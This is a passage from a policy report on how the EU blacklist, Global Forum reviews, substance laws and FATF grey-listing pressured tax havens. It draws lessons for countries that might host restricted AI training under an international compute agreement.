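
### Checking the banks

Automatic exchange relies on banks to report customers whose business they want to keep. A bank that accepts a doubtful residence form loses nothing unless somebody checks, and UBS's conduct shows what can happen without checks. The Global Forum therefore reviews whether governments supervise their banks, separately from its reviews of exchange on request.

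It looks first at the law. By the end of 2025, it had found 114 of 118 jurisdictions' legal frameworks to be complete or nearly so, according to the OECD. The ratings for practice are much worse:

| First-round rating for practice | Jurisdictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On track | 68 | 63% |
| Partially compliant | 19 | 18% |
| Non-compliant | 21 | 19% |

The Bahamas, Belize, Curaçao, the Seychelles and Vanuatu all had complete laws but were rated non-compliant in practice. In most of the weaker cases, the tax authority had checked that banks filed reports but had done little to verify them.

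The low ratings are less alarming because major financial centres, including Switzerland, Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg, Jersey and the Cayman Islands, were all rated "on track", meaning that their governments had a complete system for making banks comply and were applying it. Most of the ratings also date from 2022, and six of the 21 failing jurisdictions have since closed the main gaps in their laws.

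According to more recent OECD figures, governments examined the procedures of more than 35,000 institutions between 2022 and 2025 and conducted over 2,400 in-depth reviews. They found about 700 institutions that had substantially failed to comply. They also identified some 1.9 million accounts that banks had misreported or left out in 2022, and 1.8 million in 2023.

That is only about 1 percent of the accounts that institutions report each year. Since most institutions never had an in-depth review, the true number is certainly higher, and evaders' accounts are more likely than others to be among the errors. But many errors are probably honest mistakes, such as a missing tax number.

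Governments were lenient at first and mostly asked banks to correct their mistakes. They have since become stricter but have reported only about 4,400 penalties, some of them for late filing. Several countries still have no power to punish customers who lie about their residence on a signed form, so those customers risk punishment only from their home country, if it finds out.

The supervision has had some measurable effects. The number of reporting institutions rose by a third after 2021, and the accounts they report increased from 139 million to more than 165 million. Governments attribute about 500,000 of the accounts reported in 2022 to their checks. The number of accounts that banks listed as having no information about where the owner lived fell from over a million in 2020 to about 311,000 in the latest figures, but much of that fall came from banks that had misunderstood the category.

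In 2023 the Global Forum began a second round of reviews, covering the 99 jurisdictions that started exchanging in 2017 or 2018. Two assessors from other countries visit each jurisdiction for several days and meet the tax authority, the financial regulators and the banks. Assessors had made 91 visits by November 2025. After each visit, the jurisdiction receives a confidential report and a provisional rating, and it can correct the problems before the assessors finalise the report. This gives governments a strong incentive to act quickly, but the published ratings will reflect any corrections made after the visit.

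The review group met in Athens from 12 to 15 October 2026 with 20 of the final reports on its agenda, according to Dnews. The Global Forum planned to publish all 99 reports by the end of the year. They will be the first detailed ratings based on visits and several years of checks, and will show more reliably than the 2022 results whether banks in the main centres report the customers they once helped to hide.

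## The EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions

The EU's list penalizes countries for a poor rating from the Global Forum, and it covers other tax rules as well. The Council of the European Union's *EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes* describes its targets as countries that refused to meet the EU's tax criteria, or promised to but missed the deadline. Finance ministers adopted the first edition in December 2017. Since 2020 they have revised it twice a year, normally in February and October.

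### What the EU checks

The criteria cover tax transparency, fair taxation and measures against profit shifting. The examples below come from the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the revised EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions* (2026), which give ministers' reasons for each February 2026 decision.

| Criterion | What a jurisdiction must do | One that fell short in February 2026 |
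|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Exchange account data automatically | Guam |
| 1.2 | Hold at least a "largely compliant" rating from the Global Forum for exchange on request | Vietnam |
| 1.3 | Join the multilateral convention on tax assistance | Palau |
| 2.1 | Have no harmful preferential tax regimes | Russia |
| 2.2 | Not help companies book profits there without real activity | Turks and Caicos Islands |
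| 3.1 and 3.2 | Commit to the OECD's minimum standards against profit shifting, then apply them | Morocco (grey list) |

For most of these criteria, the EU relies on existing reviews by the OECD or the Global Forum, so it can claim to enforce international standards instead of its own. The European Commission's *EU updates list of non-cooperative tax jurisdictions* (2025) calls the criteria objective and internationally recognised. That is fair for criteria that check for a treaty or a rating, but less so for deciding whether a tax regime is "harmful", which requires judgment.

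Criterion 2.2 revives the substantial activities test, which the OECD dropped as a ground for sanctions in 2001. The EU applies a version of it to places with little or no corporate tax, which have no special tax regime to assess under criterion 2.1.

The test for automatic exchange is lenient. In February 2026 the Council asked Jordan and Montenegro to get their legal frameworks approved, but did not mention whether their banks report correctly. A criterion on the real owners of companies has been under discussion since 2016. *Effective Tax Blacklists* (Laffitte and Montagner 2025), a report for the EU Tax Observatory, notes that the EU has not yet listed any jurisdiction under it.

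### Screening and commitment letters

The Code of Conduct Group, a committee of officials from the member states, prepares the list. It was set up in 1998 to examine the member states' own tax regimes. The group compares the laws of non-EU jurisdictions (about 95, according to EY 2024) with the list's criteria. It writes to those that fall short, explaining the problem and asking for a high-level political commitment to fix it by a certain date.

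Jurisdictions that commit to reform go into Annex II of the Council's conclusions, the grey list. Those that refuse or miss their deadline go into Annex I, the blacklist. Ministers decide on the Group's advice, and the Commission gives technical help to governments that want to reform. Most jurisdictions that committed in 2017 had until the end of 2018 to change their laws, and developing countries had another year.

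The first blacklist named American Samoa, Bahrain, Barbados, Grenada, Guam, Macao, the Marshall Islands, Mongolia, Namibia, Palau, Panama, Saint Lucia, Samoa, South Korea, Trinidad and Tobago, Tunisia and the United Arab Emirates. Several well-known Caribbean centres were missing partly because the EU had suspended its screening of islands hit by that year's hurricanes. Seven weeks later ministers removed eight of the 17, including South Korea, Panama and the Emirates, because these jurisdictions had made commitments, though they had not yet changed their laws.

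Since 9 October 2026 the blacklist has had eight names. Going by the February conclusions, the reasons are:

- American Samoa and Guam don't exchange account data automatically;
- the US Virgin Islands don't either, and have three harmful tax regimes;
- Palau has not joined the multilateral convention;
- Russia has a harmful regime for international holding companies;
- Anguilla, the Turks and Caicos Islands and Vanuatu attract profits without real activity.

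In October ministers added a second complaint against Anguilla, about its exchange of information, according to HotNews.ro's *UE a scos două țări importante de pe lista sa*. The Turks and Caicos Islands left the blacklist in February 2024 and returned two years later, according to ATOZ's *Official publication of the newly updated EU list of non-cooperative tax jurisdictions*. So ministers do sometimes check whether a reform has lasted.

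They can also extend deadlines. Brunei promised to reform its exemption for foreign income by the end of 2025, then received an extension to June 2026 and another in October. It is on the grey list with the British Virgin Islands, Eswatini, Greenland, Jordan, Montenegro, Morocco, Panama, Türkiye and Vietnam.

### The costs of being on the blacklist

The EU itself imposes only a small part of the cost. Companies and national governments impose the rest.

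| Consequence | Who applies it |
|---|---|
| Some EU investment funds cannot send money through the jurisdiction | The EU institutions and the banks that manage the funds |
| Certain payments to the jurisdiction go into a report to the tax office | Companies and their advisers |
| Large groups publish separate figures for the jurisdiction | Companies |
| Tax offices monitor transactions more closely and audit more often | National tax offices |
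| At least one of four tax measures | National parliaments and tax offices |

The limits apply to EU funds including the European Fund for Sustainable Development, which supports investment in poorer countries. They are meant to stop EU money from passing through companies in listed jurisdictions on its way elsewhere. Projects inside a listed jurisdiction can still receive money directly, so most listed jurisdictions lose little under the rule.

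The first reporting duty comes from the EU directive DAC6. A&O Shearman's *EU Tax Blacklist (October 2026)* (2026) explains the German version. If a German company makes a deductible payment to a related company in a blacklisted country, the arrangement must be reported, even if saving tax was not its main purpose. The second duty falls on large multinationals, which must publish their profits and taxes. They can combine most non-EU countries into one figure but must show each blacklisted country separately. Germany applies this rule to countries that were on the blacklist on 1 March, so Panama still counts for 2026. Companies must also show a country separately if it was on the grey list on 1 March in two consecutive years.

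In December 2019 finance ministers recommended that each member state apply at least one of four defensive measures from 2021. A state could deny companies deductions for payments to listed jurisdictions, charge withholding tax on such payments, tax the income of subsidiaries there immediately, or stop exempting the dividends those subsidiaries pay. All four resemble measures the OECD had proposed in 2000. The 2019 text is guidance, and a measure has legal force only once a national parliament enacts it, although Laffitte and Montagner and eucrim's *List of Non-Cooperative Tax Jurisdictions* describe the measures as an obligation.

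Luxembourg chose to refuse deductions, as Mondaq's *EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes confirmed* explains. Suppose a Luxembourg company borrows €20 million from a related company in a listed jurisdiction and pays 5 percent interest, or €1 million a year. Normally it would deduct the interest from its taxable profit and, at a tax rate of about 24 percent, save €240,000 a year. If the lender's country doesn't tax the interest, the group keeps the whole saving. Luxembourg now refuses the deduction unless the company can show a sound commercial reason for the loan.

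The Luxembourg company bears this cost. The listed jurisdiction suffers only when groups move their lending companies elsewhere or don't set them up there. Changes to the list also take time to reach national law. Germany names the listed jurisdictions in a separate ordinance, which the government has to amend after the ministers' decision. This helps explain why Germany's penalties never applied to Vietnam.

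### Economic substance laws

The zero-tax centres had trouble meeting criterion 2.2 because a company could register there and pay no tax without employing anyone. In 2017 the EU put Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Bermuda, the Cayman Islands and others on the grey list and asked them to fix this by the end of 2018. They passed economic substance laws that took effect in January 2019.

The laws are very similar and cover companies in businesses that are easy to relocate, such as banking, insurance, fund management, shipping, group finance and intellectual property. Such a company must be managed in the jurisdiction, do its main income-earning work there, and have enough staff, premises and spending for the size of the business. A company that lends €500 million to the rest of its group from the Cayman Islands would need people there who actually decide on the loans. Companies that only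 hold shares face a lighter test. Each company reports yearly to the local authority, which can fine it, eventually remove it from the register, and tell the tax office in its parent's country.

The EU followed up on the promises. In March 2019 it blacklisted Bermuda, whose rules were incomplete, and the United Arab Emirates. Bermuda came off the list two months later, and the Emirates came off in October after passing a substance law. The EU blacklisted the Cayman Islands in February 2020 over the treatment of investment funds and removed them that October. The Emirates are relevant to an AI agreement because they have since become a host of large AI data centres, and twice in two years they made promises or changed their laws to get off an EU list. But the substance law let them keep most of their business, and a ban on certain AI work might not.

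The OECD reviews these laws, but Laffitte and Montagner report that no formal public evaluation exists, so outsiders cannot tell how well the laws work. Laffitte and Montagner cite a 2024 comparison of Mauritius and the Cayman Islands, which found that Mauritius still needed a proper regulator, adequate reporting and effective penalties. The EU's complaint against Anguilla and the Turks and Caicos Islands in February 2026 was also about enforcement.

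A more basic limit is that a company can comply with the laws and still avoid tax. If ten employees in a zero-tax centre are enough for a company that earns €50 million a year, the group pays ten salaries and no tax, and the country the profit was shifted from still loses its revenue. Laffitte and Montagner therefore think the EU should list zero-tax countries whether or not companies do real work there. Of the 13 zero- or low-tax places with substance regimes that they name, only Anguilla and the Turks and Caicos Islands are on the blacklist today.

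### Panama's return and exit

Panama left the blacklist in January 2018 after making commitments but returned in February 2020, together with the Cayman Islands, Palau and the Seychelles. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Taxation* reports the Council's explanation that none of the four had carried out its reforms in time. By February 2026, the Council's complaints were that Panama's exemption of foreign income was harmful and that the Global Forum had found the country's exchange of information on request deficient.

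Panama taxes only income earned in Panama, so a Panamanian company in a Spanish group could lend money to the group's subsidiaries in Peru and pay no Panamanian tax on the interest. Legal 500's *Panama Removed From The EU Tax Blacklist* (2026) describes how Panama addressed this with Law 526 of 28 May 2026, which the government completed with a decree in September. From 2027, companies that belong to multinational groups and earn passive income, such as interest, abroad must show economic substance in Panama to keep the exemption.

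Panama's president, José Raúl Mulino, had made leaving the list a priority since taking office in July 2024 and travelled to argue the country's case in person. Newsroom Panama's *The European Union has Removed Panama from its Tax Blacklist* (2026) quotes him promising new investment, but cautions that the effect will depend on investors and Panama's economy. The EU's tax measures would have hurt Panama only if European companies did business through it, so the government seems to have cared at least as much about its reputation as about the measures.

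On 9 October 2026 ministers moved Panama to the grey list. News reports disagree about the second complaint. Eunews reported that the Global Forum had already given Panama a new positive assessment, but the Council's announcement, quoted in RTP's *União Europeia retira Panamá e Vietname da lista de paraísos fiscais*, describes Panama as still awaiting a new assessment. La Estrella de Panamá's *Unión Europea saca a Panamá de su lista negra de paraísos fiscales* and The Brussels Times also report only that the Forum had agreed to carry one out. This fits the February conclusions, in which Panama had promised to request and be granted a review before 17 July. Eunews probably mistook the Forum's agreement to carry out a review for a positive assessment.

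Legal 500 expects Panama's review to begin in the first quarter of 2027 but gives 15 February 2027 as the deadline for Panama to be rated at least "largely compliant". These dates are hard to reconcile because a full review takes about a year. Panama will probably still be on the grey list after the EU's next update in February.

Panama became notorious through the Panama Papers, 11.5 million records that journalists published in 2016, which showed that a single Panamanian law firm had registered 214,000 shell companies. *Panama removed from EU's tax haven 'blacklist'* (Cota, 2026) quotes Luis Moreno, an economist with the Global Alliance for Tax Justice, who credits the removal to reforms Panama made after the leak, including on tax transparency. But Law 526 concerns multinational groups. A shell company that hides one person's Swiss account usually isn't part of such a group, so a foreign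 tax office still has to ask Panama for the owner's name. The EU took Panama off the blacklist before anyone had retested whether Panama answers such requests properly.

### Does the list change anything?

The most direct evidence of the list's financial effects comes from share prices. An event study uses the rest of the market to estimate how a share would normally have moved on a given day, and attributes the difference between that and its actual move to the news. If a company worth €10 billion falls by 0.3 percent on a day when its shares would normally have risen by 0.2 percent, the estimated loss is 0.5 percent, or €50 million.

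Using this kind of estimate, Rusina (2020) found that the first EU list reduced the market value of companies exposed to the listed countries by $56 billion, as Laffitte and Montagner report. They compare this with a study that puts the loss from the announcement of the global minimum tax at $112 billion or more. By that comparison, $56 billion is surprisingly large for a list of 17 mostly small jurisdictions. The four defensive measures didn't exist yet, so investors must have been worried about later penalties or bad publicity. The estimate also measures the reaction to the announcement, and eight of the 17 jurisdictions were removed within seven weeks, so it isn't good evidence of a lasting loss.

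Studies of capital flows are less consistent. Three, on lists by the OECD or the Financial Action Task Force, found no reliable effect. Two found that flows fell after the Task Force put a country on its grey list. The Task Force's lists concern money laundering, which banks take more seriously than tax issues because they can lose their licences over it, so a tax list might have less effect.

Collin (2023) compared countries on the EU's blacklist with similar ones that only just avoided it. The listed countries were much more likely to join the Inclusive Framework, the OECD's forum for negotiating measures against profit shifting, and somewhat more likely to limit unfair tax practices. But he found no significant effect on offshore wealth, foreign investment or profit shifting. The comparison probably understates how much the whole process influenced governments, because some countries may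 have only just stayed off the blacklist by giving in to the same demands. Jersey passed its substance law without ever being on the blacklist.

In 2015 Ecuador imposed a stronger penalty than the EU's, a surtax on companies whose ultimate owners were in a country on Ecuador's own blacklist. Almost all of the owners switched to countries off the list, and the companies' reported profits and tax bills rose. The surtax applied to every affected company every year, while the EU's measures apply only to particular payments and vary by member state.

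The EU list also covers very little of the business it is meant to discourage. Laffitte and Montagner find that multinationals report only about 1 percent of their foreign profits in the listed countries. Of the French companies they studied, about 15 percent had ownership links to a country on France's own, similar list, and about 60 percent to a country on a broader academic list of tax havens. The share linked to France's listed countries fell over time, but only because France removed countries from the list.

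### A list based on tax rates

Laffitte and Montagner propose stricter versions of the current criteria and several new ones. Countries would have to pass the Global Forum's review of automatic exchange in practice as well as in law, and commit to a register of companies' real owners. Residence or citizenship schemes that the OECD considers risky would also count against a country, as would a zero rate of corporate tax. They exempt countries in the poorer half of the world, which may fail the criteria because they lack staff. These changes would raise the list's coverage from 1 percent to between 15 and 20 percent of foreign profits.

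One of the new criteria concerns tax credits that get around the 15 percent minimum tax. If a company earns 100, owes 20 in tax and receives a refundable credit of 10, it pays a net 10, or 10 percent. But the minimum tax rules treat the credit as extra income, so they calculate the rate as 20 divided by 110, or 18.2 percent, and no top-up is due. The report names Barbados, Bermuda, Hungary and Singapore as countries that have introduced or announced such credits alongside the minimum tax.

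Their main proposal is to test the effective rate, the tax multinationals actually pay as a share of their profits in a country. The data come from the country-by-country reports that large groups have filed since 2016. From 2020 to 2022 the effective rate was below 7.5 percent in 27 countries, including Singapore, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. A limit of 10 percent would add 13 countries, and a limit of 15 percent another 14. Of these 54 countries, only Guam and Panama were on the EU's blacklist when the report appeared in June 2025.

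Like the OECD's twelve-agreement test in 2009, the rate test is one that anyone can check, and it would be harder to satisfy with formal changes alone. No government could pass by redesigning a regime if its companies still paid 6 percent. The data have weaknesses, though. Some groups count dividends from their subsidiaries as profit, so the same profit appears twice and the rate looks too low. Laffitte and Montagner also use a version that corrects for this. The average can also make a jurisdiction's taxation look higher than it is for some companies, because it combines those with special deals and those that pay the full rate.

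A more serious objection is political, because a country with real factories and a low tax rate could fairly complain that it was breaking no agreed rule. The minimum tax weakens that complaint, but only for the largest corporate groups. A longer list would also be harder to use, because member states can refuse deductions for payments to Vanuatu at little cost to their own companies but could hardly do the same for payments to Singapore.

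### Member states and powerful countries

In 2017 the charity Oxfam applied the EU's criteria and produced a longer list than the EU's. Critics mainly object that the list cannot include EU member states. The Council answers that the Code of Conduct Group also monitors member states' tax measures, according to the release reproduced by RegFollower.

The Group's record partly supports this. Laffitte and Montagner count 98 tax measures in member states that it has classed as harmful since 1998. The five members on the academic list of tax havens averaged 7.8 each, and the other 20 averaged three. The Group is plainly willing to criticise members, and they have to abolish or amend the regimes it classes as harmful. But they never face listing, denied deductions or withholding taxes. EU law on free movement would probably prevent France from applying such penalties to Luxembourg anyway.

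It is less clear that many member states would fail the EU's present tests. None of the countries that Laffitte and Montagner name as failing the test on exchange of information on request is a member state. Croatia, Estonia, Malta and Romania would fail the stricter version of the test on automatic exchange, and Cyprus and Malta have residence or citizenship schemes that the OECD considers risky. The effective-rate test would catch Luxembourg and the Netherlands. The criticism that the EU wrote rules its members could mostly meet is therefore stronger than the criticism that it exempts them from those rules.

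Large countries also get more time than small ones. The EU accepts the American position on automatic exchange, although it has blacklisted three American territories. Türkiye has still not started exchanging account data with one member state, presumably Cyprus, which it does not recognise. The Council has asked it to comply in eleven sets of conclusions since February 2021. In the latest, in February 2026, the Council regretted the lack of progress and confirmed that a country must exchange data with every member state to pass criterion 1.1. Türkiye remains on the grey list, while American Samoa and Guam, which fail the same criterion, have been on the blacklist since 2017.

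The Council's blacklisting of Russia in February 2023 is weak evidence that size does not protect a country, because it came a year after the invasion of Ukraine, when the EU had little left to lose in its relations with Moscow. Nouwen's 2021 study of the Code of Conduct Group, which Laffitte and Montagner cite, concludes that policy goals may influence the Group's decisions. Some of the likelier hosts for restricted AI work, such as the Gulf states, have energy, money and strategic value to offer, so members of an AI agreement would be tempted to show them the same patience the EU has shown Türkiye.

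## Which kinds of pressure changed the havens' behaviour

When the EU blacklists a country, it damages the country's reputation, exposes European companies that deal with it to extra taxes, and often offers help with reforms. Panama and Vietnam changed their laws under all three at once, so it is hard to attribute the changes to any one of them. The earlier campaigns also combined several kinds of outside pressure on havens.

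| Lever | Who bore the cost | How fast havens reacted | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | The listed country, through its reputation | Most of the 35 places on the OECD's 2000 list made a commitment within two years | Mostly letters, later treaties |
| Defensive measures by states | Companies that do business through the haven | About a year, for the zero-tax centres that the EU put on its grey list in 2017 | Laws on economic substance, unevenly enforced |
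| Market access | Foreign banks with American investments | Four years from the passage of FATCA to the first deductions | Laws and the banks' daily practice |
| Prosecution of firms | The bank and its clients | Under eight months from the UBS summons to the first names | Practice at once, the general rule soon after |
| Reciprocal promises | Each haven, but less if its rivals moved too | Hardly at all from 2002 to 2008; three to four years after the 2014 agreement on automatic exchange | Only paper at first, then laws and practice |
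| Technical help | Mainly the OECD and the EU | Under a year in Vietnam in 2026 | Administrative practice and some laws |

How far havens went depended on what outsiders asked for as well as on the kind of pressure they used. Sending the OECD a letter of commitment did almost no harm to a haven's business, particularly if the letter had a condition attached, and naming a haven was usually enough to get one. Automatic reporting threatened a large part of the business, and few havens accepted it for all their foreign customers until their banks could lose money in the United States and their main competitors were accepting it too.

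The effect of technical help is the hardest to judge, because governments mostly received it while under other pressure. The OECD's joint negotiations for small jurisdictions led to more than 100 treaties after the G20's 2009 threat, and Vietnam received training while it was on the EU's blacklist. Such help probably speeds up reforms that governments already want, but there is little sign that it persuades unwilling governments to reform.

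### Reputation among investors

The political scientist J.C. Sharman thinks a blacklist can work without sanctions because it damages a country's reputation among investors. Some withdraw their money, or the government fears that they will, and it reforms to get off the list before the losses grow. *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) collects the ways Sharman and others expect a listing to hurt. A financial centre that depends on large institutions may lose them even before the list appears, because they care about their own reputations. Payments may slow because banks check them more closely. Local bankers who fear these losses then start to argue for reform, which changes the politics inside the haven.

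This would explain why Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, which served many large companies, made their commitments before the OECD's 2000 list came out. The explanation works less well for clients who were hiding money, because a tax evader could use a list of places that refuse to share information to choose where to open an account.

Sharman's history of the OECD campaign also shows how a haven can resist the pressure of being listed. In Sullivan's summary, the havens won because they "kept the battle at a rhetorical level" and, with the support of sympathetic outsiders, accused the OECD in turn. A listing hurts only if investors accept that the country deserves it, and many people agreed with the havens that a club of rich countries was punishing them for low taxes.

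### Did listed havens lose business?

Kudrle (2009), in *Did blacklisting hurt the tax havens?*, tested whether listed havens suffered the expected losses. He used past values of eight measures of banking activity, such as the deposits and loans that banks reported for each haven, to predict later values. A drop below the prediction just after a haven was listed would count as evidence of harm. He studied one list by the Financial Action Task Force and two by the OECD, and looked at removals as well as additions.

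The results of Kudrle's study varied widely, with some measures falling after a listing and others rising. According to Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, the study covered 38 havens between 2000 and 2007 and found little systematic effect on their share of global finance. Kudrle concluded that investors probably base their decisions on things other than the lists.

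This doesn't refute Sharman, because a government that fears losses may give in before any money leaves. The havens with the most to lose may also be missing from the listed group, since six jurisdictions stayed off the 2000 list by promising reforms in advance. But Kudrle's results make it unlikely that listing regularly drove much business away from havens before 2008, so a haven that waited to see what happened to the others would have had little reason to hurry.

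### How the Task Force's lists work through banks

The Task Force's lists, which concern money laundering and terrorist financing, are a useful comparison because they seem to have changed more laws than the OECD's early lists, with hardly any official sanctions. The Task Force listed some two dozen jurisdictions in 2000 and 2001 and had removed them all by 2006. According to Case-Ruchala and Nance, its members then suspended the process, largely because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund strongly criticised it.

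Under the system in place since 2010, the Financial Action Task Force publishes after each meeting the names of countries with serious defects in their rules. Most go on what bankers call the grey list, for governments that have promised to fix the defects. Up to 2020, the Task Force had asked its members to take countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea. For the other listed countries, the list was formally little more than a notice.

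Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks enforce blacklists. Regulators require banks to know who their customers are and to look harder at risky ones, and they fine banks that fail to, but they don't say exactly what makes a customer risky. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse put these fines at close to $2 billion in 2021. Banks can easily add a list of countries with weak rules to their risk models.

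Suppose a Filipino nurse in Los Angeles sends $300 a month to her parents. If the Philippines goes on the grey list, her bank may ask her for more documents, hold the transfer for a few days or raise its fee. A bank that handles few such transfers may decide they aren't worth the risk and stop. Banks and firms in the Philippines then lose money and complain to their government. Morse found that foreign banks' lending to the Philippines hardly changed when the country was first listed, but fell steeply as the Task Force threatened to move it to a higher level. Remittance companies were among the main supporters of a new law.

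The OECD's tax lists carried no comparable penalty. A bank risked no fine for having customers in a country on the 2000 list, so it had little reason to change how it treated them.

### What Morse measured

Morse's main evidence is the spread of strong laws that make financing terrorism a crime. About 20 countries had such a law in 2009, and more than 100 did some six years later. None of the countries that the Task Force later listed had one in 2009. Almost every listed country had adopted one within 60 months, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries. Countries where cross-border banking mattered most acted fastest. Germany and Brazil, which were never listed, took longer than some listed countries.

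This is good evidence that the listing process changes laws, though weaker than it looks, because countries usually had to adopt the law to get off the list. It also shows little about whether countries enforced those laws. Morse found that countries with comprehensive laws had fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks afterwards, but cautioned that a government that passes such a law is probably also taking other measures against terrorism.

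Whether listing costs a country money is more doubtful. Morse found that banks' cross-border liabilities, mostly deposits and debt, fell when a country was listed between 2010 and 2015. Case-Ruchala and Nance repeated the calculation and noticed that gaps in the data on other economic variables had cut the sample from 3,288 quarterly observations to 656, and from 47 listed countries to 10. When they left out those variables, the effect stayed about the same for the 10 countries but disappeared when they included all 47. They also found no effect on foreign investment in shares and bonds.

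Without the other variables, another event at the time of a listing could hide a real effect, and the two researchers don't claim to have shown that listing has none. But the original result evidently depended on which countries had complete data. The researchers suggest that officials may believe in the lists' financial power because their picture of how banks behave is out of date. A country list is also a crude signal for a large bank that checks its customers against many lists and can buy detailed profiles of individual clients.

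Other studies do find losses. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, by Collin, Cook and Soramäki, used data from SWIFT, the network through which banks exchange payment messages, and found that grey-listed countries received fewer payments, a fall that Lagarda and Verastegui put at 7 to 10 percent. It found no consistent effect on payments sent and little sign of an effect on trade. Kida and Paetzold's *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, found a large fall in capital inflows.

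Lagarda and Verastegui compared money flows just before and just after the Task Force published its decisions, and separately over the surrounding quarters. They estimate that inflows to listed countries fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, so a country that produces $10 billion a quarter would receive $130 million to $260 million less. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries open to trade. Only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows returned after a country left the list, probably because rebuilding a relationship with a foreign bank takes longer than ending one.

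The newer studies separate the effects of listing from those of other events better than Kudrle could, but their results still depend heavily on the sample and the method. Grey-listing probably makes it slower and more expensive for poorer countries to receive money, but whether it moves large amounts of capital is quite uncertain. Governments apparently reform anyway, either because listing does impose costs on their banks or because their banks expect it to.

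### The case that only market access counts

Hakelberg (2016), in *Coercion in international tax cooperation*, doubts that havens would ever give way without a threat from a great power. Cooperation leaves them worse off, because they lose foreign clients. Rich countries could in theory compensate them, but it is hard to persuade voters to pay tax havens. Money paid to a haven's government also wouldn't support wages and jobs as well as the foreign business did. That leaves coercion, and only a government with a large internal market can credibly threaten to close that market to havens.

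Hakelberg argues in *The Domestic Origins of International Tax Co-operation* that a country with a large enough financial market can impose the rules on the places to which money would flee. Many people had expected cooperation to fail because capital would always move to whichever country stayed out. FATCA fits Hakelberg's argument well. After decades of resistance, more than 100 countries, including all the major offshore centres, agreed to exchange account information automatically once American law had put their banks' investments at risk.

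A large market is not enough by itself. *Power in International Tax Politics*, a book chapter that develops the same theory, compares the United States with the EU, whose internal market is of similar size. Tax in the EU is a matter for the member states, so the European Commission has no power to penalise a foreign bank or government that breaks its tax standards. The US Treasury could rely on one law and one tax authority, whereas the EU has to recommend measures and wait for its members to enact them.

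The EU's list therefore shows the effect of naming havens when the penalties are weaker. *The Impact of Tax Blacklisting* (2023), a World Bank working paper, attributes the lack of any clear effect on offshore wealth or shifted profits largely to the omission from the list of most of the places that host them. *Does the threat of being blacklisted change behavior*, from the Brookings Institution, roughly estimates that the EU's screening made the OECD's Inclusive Framework about 15 percent larger. But joining a forum is a much smaller concession for a country than giving up a tax regime.

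Pressures other than the threat of losing market access also changed havens' behaviour. Jersey and the other zero-tax centres passed substance laws to satisfy the EU, which had not threatened to close its market to them. Havens signed hundreds of treaties in 2009 after a threat that did not commit any government to act. Britain got its own territories to change partly through its political power over them. In these cases havens gave up less than FATCA required, and they seem to have kept more of their business where the pressure was weaker.

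### Levers that governments pulled together

The effects of the different kinds of pressure are particularly hard to separate between 2008 and 2010. The United States began its case against UBS in the middle of 2008, just before the financial crisis left governments short of money. UBS settled in February 2009, the remaining secrecy countries gave in during March, and the G20 met in April. The Task Force published its first new list in February 2010, and Congress passed FATCA a month later. A depositor who closed a Zurich account in spring 2010 could have been reacting to almost any of these events.

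The studies of bank deposits control for the financial crisis. But if another event affected one pair of countries more than the rest, as the UBS case did for Americans in Switzerland, and came at about the same time as a treaty, the studies can't separate its effect from the treaty's.

Some conclusions hold up in spite of this:

- Naming and conditional promises achieved little without a credible threat. The 30 tax havens that the OECD still listed as falling short in April 2009 had signed only 45 agreements between them, and the world's havens signed more than 300 in the rest of that year.
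- Prosecution got UBS clients' names out of Switzerland, but the coming G20 summit better explains why the other OECD members with bank secrecy accepted the general standard.
- FATCA had an effect of its own. Most governments negotiated over it after 2010, when the G20's list was nearly empty and no longer frightened anyone.

Nobody can say how much each kind of pressure contributed in 2009, or whether the G20's threat would have worked if depositors had not just seen a large Swiss bank hand over client names. The evidence also doesn't separate the effect of reputation from that of money, since Swiss ministers had reason to worry about both that spring.

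Campaigners also can't recreate the financial crisis, which made voters angry at banks and left the Swiss government responsible for rescuing UBS. American prosecutors therefore faced an unusually weak opponent. The same pressure in a calmer year would probably achieve less.

### Why some havens did well after complying

Most of the successful centres kept much of their business when they gave up secrecy. The Cayman Islands committed in 2000 to exchanging tax information on request, and deposits there had tripled by 2007. This is weak evidence, because exchange on request exposed few depositors. Automatic exchange was a better test. After it began, foreigners' deposits in havens fell by roughly a fifth, but most owners of offshore wealth kept it offshore and began to pay tax on it.

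Suppose a centre manages $100 billion for foreigners and charges them 1 percent, or $1 billion a year. If 22 percent of the money leaves, and the centre has to cut its fee to 0.8 percent because it no longer sells secrecy, it still earns about $620 million a year. A government can survive that painful loss, particularly if the world's wealth is growing and rival centres lose their secretive clients at the same time.

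The campaign against hidden accounts also left the centres free to register companies, manage investment funds and let multinationals book profits at low rates. Multinationals booked $1 trillion in tax havens in 2022, long after most havens had accepted automatic exchange. The substance laws may have created some local jobs, because companies had to hire people to keep their tax advantage. These benefits help explain why havens complied without the payments in Elsayyad and Konrad's model.

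Smaller havens had fewer alternatives. Morse notes that for a time no foreign bank would deal with Vanuatu or Nauru. Some Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now have one, which can charge more. Money-laundering checks caused only part of this, as banks also faced stricter capital rules after the financial crisis. Banks do not automatically return once a government has made the reforms asked of it, so a country's old reputation can keep harming it.

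The prosperous centres were mostly large and well run to begin with, and nobody knows how much they would have earned if they had kept their secrecy. Their survival shows that they could afford to comply, but it doesn't show that complying was good for business.

A compute haven might find compliance affordable for a similar reason. If an agreement restricted only certain training runs, a data centre owner could rent the same chips to other customers and would lose mainly the premium restricted developers would pay. If the agreement limited the number of chips a country could host, the haven would have much less business left, and the agreement's members would probably have to offer it something in return.

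## What a country hosting AI data centres needs from abroad

FATCA worked on the tax havens because their banks could not do without American investments. A compute haven would also need imports, starting with chips, that other countries could withhold. But the countries most likely to host large AI data centres are richer and more powerful than most places on the OECD's lists. A working data centre could also run for years on what it has already imported.

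### Who hosts advanced chips

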